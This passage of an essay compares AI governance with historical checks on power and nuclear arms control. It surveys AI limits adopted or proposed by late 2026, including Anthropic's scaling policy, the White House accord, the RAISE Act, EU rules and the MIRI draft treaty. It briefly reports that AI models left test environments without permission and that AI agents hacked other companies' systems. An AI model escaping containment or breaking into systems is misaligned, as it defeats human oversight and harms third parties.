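| Two at 50% | 50% | 50% |
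| Five at 20% | 20% | 80% |
| One at 60%, four at 10% | 40% | 60% |
| One at 90%, four at 2.5% | about 81% | about 19% |

Five equal rivals have more room for a deal than two, because each has a smaller chance of winning and gains more from a guarantee. A deal is also possible at higher levels of overconfidence than with two rivals. Each of the five could put its own chance of winning at 44%, more than double the true 20%, and a deal would still be possible. Once one rival is far ahead, however, the number of others makes almost no difference to the room for a deal.

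The model leaves out how hard it is to get five parties to sign. Unlike Rhode Island in 1788, a company that stays out while the others slow down might win the race.

Limits on AI companies may not need the consent of company heads. Companies are subject to law, as the army was when Congress put atomic energy under civilian control, so it may be possible to set limits at home for as long as legislators are willing and able to act. That period could end too. Hadshar worries that if AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to serve its citizens.

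The Foreign Affairs article notes that governments built nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control, whereas private companies build most AI, for profit, and move faster than governments can regulate them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb plants under public ownership, but no legislature has done the same with the leading AI companies, whose business depends on selling wide access to their models.

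### No single date of arrival

Hiroshima and Sputnik each made a new power public in a single day, but AI has had no comparable event. The Foreign Affairs article argues that this makes public support harder to win, because people cannot yet see the scale of the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The article argues that these incidents are unlikely to create lasting pressure, since they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

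Hiroshima did not produce an agreement, and the most likely missed opportunity for one, Bohr's proposal, came before the bomb was dropped. Most of the constitutional checks did not follow the sudden appearance of a new technology either. West Germany, for example, set rules for an army that grew by enlistment.

The lack of a date causes a more specific problem for "if-then" agreements, because somebody has to define the event that makes them binding. The parties to the Moon Agreement could argue for years about whether mining there was about to become feasible. For AI, the event might be a certain test score, or machines doing a certain share of AI research. Companies run many of the relevant tests themselves, and a company close to the threshold would have a reason to doubt the result.

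Some people who call AI a constitutional moment think it may last years, decades or longer. They use the phrase more loosely than Ackerman, for any period in which a society has to renegotiate its basic norms and institutions. On this view, the only urgent work is to avoid catastrophe and keep power spread widely enough that people can go on arguing about the rest.

Much in the historical cases fits the view that limits can be set gradually. West Germany added checks over almost twenty years, but it could do so only because no one had seized power in the meantime. People who hold this view about AI also fear that AI will by default concentrate power in the hands of those who control it. If it does, most people could keep the formal right to renegotiate for decades after losing the power to use it.

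AI may also leave legislators less time to act than earlier technologies did, because it can spread faster. Factories that changed from steam to electricity had to rebuild one by one. A company or a student can start using a new AI model without building anything, and students have used AI at universities that had not yet adopted a policy on it.

### Counting chips and copies

Inspectors can weigh uranium, but the Foreign Affairs article argues that they could not track AI nearly as well, because people can copy, transfer and adapt a model. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that other countries could observe, and that none of these is likely to help with artificial general intelligence. It expects international controls on AI to be weaker than those on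 weapons, as they have been for technologies such as radio and the internet. The centre's director, Michael Horowitz (not the Horowitz who wrote *Constitution-Making*), objects to the whole comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an article for the magazine AI Frontiers. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and so too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to serve as a basis for policy.

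These objections are strongest for finished models, because a model is a file and nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The objections are weaker for training, since developers need many thousands of specialised chips to train the strongest models. Few companies can make those chips, and the data centres that house them use enough electricity to be hard to hide. The consultants of 1946 wanted international control of mines and plants for a similar reason, because a breach would be visible there.

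Chips are still a poorer measure than uranium. A bomb needs a physical minimum of plutonium, while developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. A limit on chips that covered every dangerous system one year could miss some a few years later.

Counting was harder in the nuclear case than the comparison suggests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests, when the United States insisted on at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer the two countries agreed to ban all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Governments that cannot verify a complete ban may still agree to ban the part they can observe.

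Scientists prepared for the test-ban talks in the summer of 1958, when experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a network to detect nuclear tests. That was five years before there was a treaty. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay on lessons from nuclear verification for AI, Panda (2026) advises doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Panda also warns against planning for the worst case. An inspector who insists on certainty will reject every scheme, and on one reading the Americans did that in 1963.

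The more a violator could gain from one undetected breach, the more reliable a treaty's verification must be. That gain was small for warheads in orbit in 1967 and large for atomic plants in 1946. If a single secret training run could give its owner a lasting lead, AI resembles the 1946 case, and verification would have to be almost free of error. If rivals could catch up in months, a system that found most violations might be enough. Nobody has settled which is true, and the answer could change with the speed of AI progress.

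The Foreign Affairs article also argues that admirers of the nuclear order give its institutions too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including the threat of losing military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and South Africa built six warheads before dismantling them as apartheid ended. Luck also played a part in avoiding nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

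This history weakens the case for an "IAEA for AI", which Altman and others have supported, unless its advocates can say which governments would apply the pressure and to whom. It weakens the general case for early limits less, because domestic limits need no foreign agreement. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

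### Jet engines in 1920 and the Americas in 1494

Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, objects to early limits of any kind. He has compared restricting superhuman AI now with banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and engineers made jets safe by building them, watching them fail and improving them, so nobody in 1920 could have written their safety rules.

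However, governments did write lasting rules for aircraft at about that time. The Paris convention of 1919 gave each country sovereignty over the air above its territory and required aircraft to have a nationality and a certificate of airworthiness. Jets fly under the same principles today, because who is responsible for an aircraft and whose permission it needs don't depend on its engine. LeCun's comparison is a good argument against technical standards for machines that do not exist, but a weaker one against a rule that no single person may command all of them.

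The 1899 ban on bombing from the air is a less encouraging precedent. At The Hague, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. None of them yet had an aircraft that could do it well, and they limited the ban to five years because they could not predict how the technology would develop. In 1907, with airships flying, Germany, France and Russia did not sign the renewal, and in the First World War bombs fell on London and Paris. Governments had agreed to the limit when nobody knew who would gain from breaking it. Once the weapon became practical, several dropped the limit, and the expiry date let them do so simply by not renewing it.

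Early rules can also lock in mistakes. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and by June 1494 Spain and Portugal had agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide the lands beyond Europe along a line in the Atlantic. Neither kingdom had a map of the Americas or could measure longitude accurately, and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. The joint expedition to mark the line never took place. Even so, the treaty helped keep peace between the two kingdoms and gave Portugal its claim to Brazil, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

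The Treaty of Tordesillas shows that it matters who negotiates an agreement, as well as how early. Spain and Portugal were both uncertain what lay on each side of the line, and they reached a deal that suited them both. The people who lived there had no part in it. An agreement between the United States and China on sharing the benefits of superintelligence could likewise be fair to both countries while giving everyone else no say. The division did not last, as Portuguese settlers pushed far west of the line and the two crowns abandoned it in 1750, but by then they had colonised most of South America.

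### Fixing a floor

One response to the worry about early mistakes is to settle very little. People who disagree about the best future may still agree to rule out a few outcomes, such as a dictator who never dies or AI systems designed to lie about whether they suffer. Under this proposal, governments would fix only those prohibitions and leave everything else open to revision. Its advocates add that doing nothing can also make some choices hard to reverse. Companies already publish documents on how their models should behave, and if those models help train the next ones, assumptions that a few employees wrote in a hurry could last a long time.

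The Basic Law comes closest to this design, since its eternity clause sets a minimum that cannot be amended and the rest can be. The American founding shows the risk, since one of the things the founders protected from amendment until 1808 was the import of enslaved people.

A minimum limit that everyone accepts may be too vague to stop anyone. Almost all governments would sign a ban on permanent dictatorship, including some dictatorships, which would deny that it applied to them. People who see a breach coming need a rule whose violation they can all recognise, preferably before the dictator is secure. A rule that an election must take place by a fixed date, or that no one person may control a country's autonomous weapons, gives earlier warning than a ban on tyranny. Such rules are also much harder to agree on, because a president with a large majority, or a company about to win a defence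 contract, can see at once what they would lose.

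## Checks on AI adopted or proposed by late 2026

By the end of November 2026, companies and governments had adopted many limits on AI, and campaigners had drafted stronger ones. Most of the limits in force are not checks, because nobody can use them to stop or punish an AI company or a government against its will. The historical cases suggest four questions to ask about each limit: whom it binds, who can undo it, who enforces it, and whether it came before the power it restrains.

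### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop when a competitor is close behind.

The pledge was not entrenched. Anthropic's board could change the policy, and no regulator could hold the company to it. The pledge also did not bind Anthropic's competitors, so a pause would have set the company back most in a close race, when a pause was most likely to be needed.

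There are fair arguments for the change. One company's pause does little for safety if the others carry on, and Anthropic had to guess which dangers to plan for when it wrote the policy in 2023. Because the text was public, outsiders could at least see what Anthropic had dropped.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

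Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that the one-page text asks for. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team tests whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator tests it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and must make sure the company fixes any faults.

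No court can enforce the accord, and a company can leave at any time, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so a company can choose and pay its own auditor. Even if that auditor found a serious fault, it would have no power to delay a release.

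The text says its measures could later become laws or regulations. The United Nations resolutions on space were not binding either, and they led to a treaty only because both superpowers wanted one. People involved in the accord disagree about whether more should follow. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

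### Executive orders

American presidents can issue executive orders without Congress, but the next president can revoke them. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. The AGORA policy database lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct.

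In June 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI. The order asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Early access helps officials learn about a danger but does not by itself let them stop the release.

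### Laws in New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state's attorney general can seek fines. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Because that is a small sum for companies of this size, the Act is better at producing information than at preventing dangerous releases.

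Illinois state law now requires audits, so skipping one is illegal rather than just a broken promise. Such a law may also become harder to repeal over time, because auditors will build businesses on the requirement and have a reason to defend it, as Social Security recipients defended that programme.

Congress could override both state laws by an ordinary vote. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

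The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and take the model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules can be weakened only if the Commission proposes a change and the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments approve it.

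This meets the definition of a check used for the historical cases. The Commission can bar a model from the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from training that model in Texas or an American agency from using it.

### The Shenzhen understanding

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has a settled way to combine technical testing, security policy and diplomacy on AI.

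The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said only that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second.

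VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". That wording contains no specific rule about military operations. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

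A written version would still be hard to verify, because the tracking stations and satellites that can detect a rocket launch cannot show whether an officer weighed a decision or simply accepted the software's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

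The understanding could still lead to a firmer agreement. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the subject has already widened once. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also began with spoken statements, though both governments had then publicly said much the same thing. The next obvious occasion to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing was the G20 summit that the United States was due to host in Miami in December 2026.

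| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic | Its board | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Six companies | Each company, for itself | Nobody outside the companies |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Any president | The president |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | New York's legislature and governor, or Congress | New York's attorney general |
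| EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU | EU institutions, by new legislation | European Commission |
| Shenzhen understanding | The American and Chinese governments | Either government | Nobody |

All of these measures came before superintelligence, if it ever arrives, but most came after the systems that alarmed people enough to act. The White House accord followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In this way it resembles the Bill of Rights, which Congress drafted after the new government had started work. The Shenzhen understanding may have come before the power it concerns was in use, since no government has said that it lets AI start a major operation alone.

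### A treaty to halt the largest training runs

Several groups have designed stronger checks. The most detailed is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American group expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

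Most of the treaty's clauses follow Cold War arms control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its central idea is closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme of 1946, because it controls physical inputs and does not rely on judging what each developer intends. The limits are based on the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No report or approval |
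| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers hand over code and data, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from specific exceptions such as medical technology |

The ban would start at a lower amount of training computation than some already released models had used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ calculations. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

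A second rule would require each country, within 120 days, to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, they would reach 10²² in about a week and 10²⁴ only after two years of continuous work. The rule would therefore make the largest runs impractical on hardware that inspectors cannot see. It would do less to enforce the limit on further training, because the same 16 chips could pass 10²³ in about ten weeks.

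Better training methods would weaken both limits over time. The paper cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ calculations when the treaty began would need only 10²² a little over four years later, and nobody would have to report it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient, which they admit is controversial. This ban is also the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it. For verification, they rely on interviews with researchers, intelligence agencies, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

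### Vetoes over inspection and amendment

The treaty would create an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A country that suspected another of cheating could request a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Each country might face up to 20 of these inspections a year, far more than the Soviet Union was willing to accept in the test-ban talks of 1963.

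However, the Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Stalin wanted the same protection in November 1946, when he accepted inspectors only if they were subject to the Security Council veto.

Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have continuing access to the declared facilities, and each government would run its own intelligence effort. If a country found credible evidence of a serious breach, it could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres, without asking the Council first. Other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. The Council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, a member that had launched a strike could probably block a finding against itself.

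The treaty therefore relies on the threat of force between the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. That may be true if the evidence of a violation is also clear, but a country that mistook a permitted data centre for a banned one could start a war.

The rules for changing the treaty also favour the two founders. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees on them, even if other parties object. Those parties may send suggestions, but the Council need not adopt them. By contrast, an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty binds only the states that accept it. In *Article XIV*, from a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any party could propose an amendment.

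Because the Council needs consensus, neither the United States nor China could weaken or strengthen the treaty alone. Yet this limit needs regular strengthening to keep its effect. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If one member refused each time while methods improved, the text would stay unchanged but restrict less and less. Japan's Article 9 also kept its wording while its effect shrank, although in that case governments changed the interpretation.

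The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let a country leave on twelve months' notice, but only after it had removed or disabled its large groups of chips. They wrote this rule with North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind, and they concede that it would be hard to apply. They also suggest switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

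They accept that no government was ready to sign such a treaty in 2025 and describe stages that could lead up to it. The first includes a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders ruling out certain uses of AI. The Shenzhen understanding partly overlaps with this proposed declaration but has no published text.

### Publishing the research

Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, take almost the opposite view of research. They present their scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each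 could destroy the computers the others need for AI.

Verification in Plan A depends mainly on this openness. If all research must be public, a secret project is a breach whatever its purpose, just as any national uranium mine would have been a breach under the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme. Governments could follow the technology and adjust the limits as it improved. They would have to do this for eleven years, so a real agreement would need a way to change its rules quickly without letting any single government stall.

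Plan A's nearest precedent is the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which relied on each superpower's ability to respond in kind. The plan also fits the bargaining model, in which rivals have much more room for a deal when they are equal than when one clearly leads. Plan A would deliberately create that room by letting the followers catch up.

For the same reason, the leaders have the most to lose by agreeing. An American government that believed it was well ahead in AI would face pressure to keep its methods secret, as Congress kept industrial atomic information even from Britain in 1946. Publication would also help anyone outside the deal, because better methods reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs, which is why Scher and colleagues would ban such research. The choice between the two plans depends partly on whether a secret laboratory or a secret stock of chips is easier to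 find.

Larsen and colleagues wrote a scenario because they think trying to describe in detail how an AI policy proposal would succeed exposes serious flaws in most of them. That is a useful test, but a scenario can pass it by assuming the hardest step, as this one does with the deal of 2029. Even in their scenario, the plan works imperfectly and only just in time.

### A constitutional convention for AI

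The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is named after the atomic proposal of 1946 and models its procedure on the American founding. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, brought it together in July 2024. He wants a treaty to create a global organisation with strict bans and oversight, and he blames the original plan's failure partly on how governments negotiate treaties. He argues in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* for an assembly in which no state has a veto, and adds in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025) that the United States, China and other powerful states should have more weight in it than the rest.

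In 2024 Guerreschi proposed starting small, as the Americans had at Annapolis in 1786. Under his plan in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, as few as seven varied states would design the process and gradually attract dozens more. The assembly's charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states ratified it. For the thirteen American states, that share rounds up to nine, the number Article VII of the US Constitution required.

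The nine-state rule worked in 1788 because the union could manage for a while without Rhode Island. A charter for AI that left out the United States or China would leave out a country whose companies lead the field. Guerreschi has since moved towards the same conclusion, writing in his account of the Coalition's 2026 campaign that a treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter without those two, and that the outcome is "in the hands of two men", Trump and Xi. Each of them therefore has a veto in practice, whatever the assembly's rules.

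The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is trying to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump, such as Vice President JD Vance and Sam Altman. It has written a memo of more than 350 pages on how to reach them and holds private consultations in Washington on what a treaty would contain. By its own account, it had raised only $70,000 in total by 2026. Guerreschi describes the window for a treaty as "narrow but real" and expects better conditions in 2025 to 2027 than at any later time he can foresee. He cites Trump's liking for deals, Xi's calls for global rules on AI, and polls in which 77% of American voters support a strong treaty. These reasons rest on current leaders and public opinion, not on uncertainty about who will win the AI race, so the window could close with an election or a change of mind.
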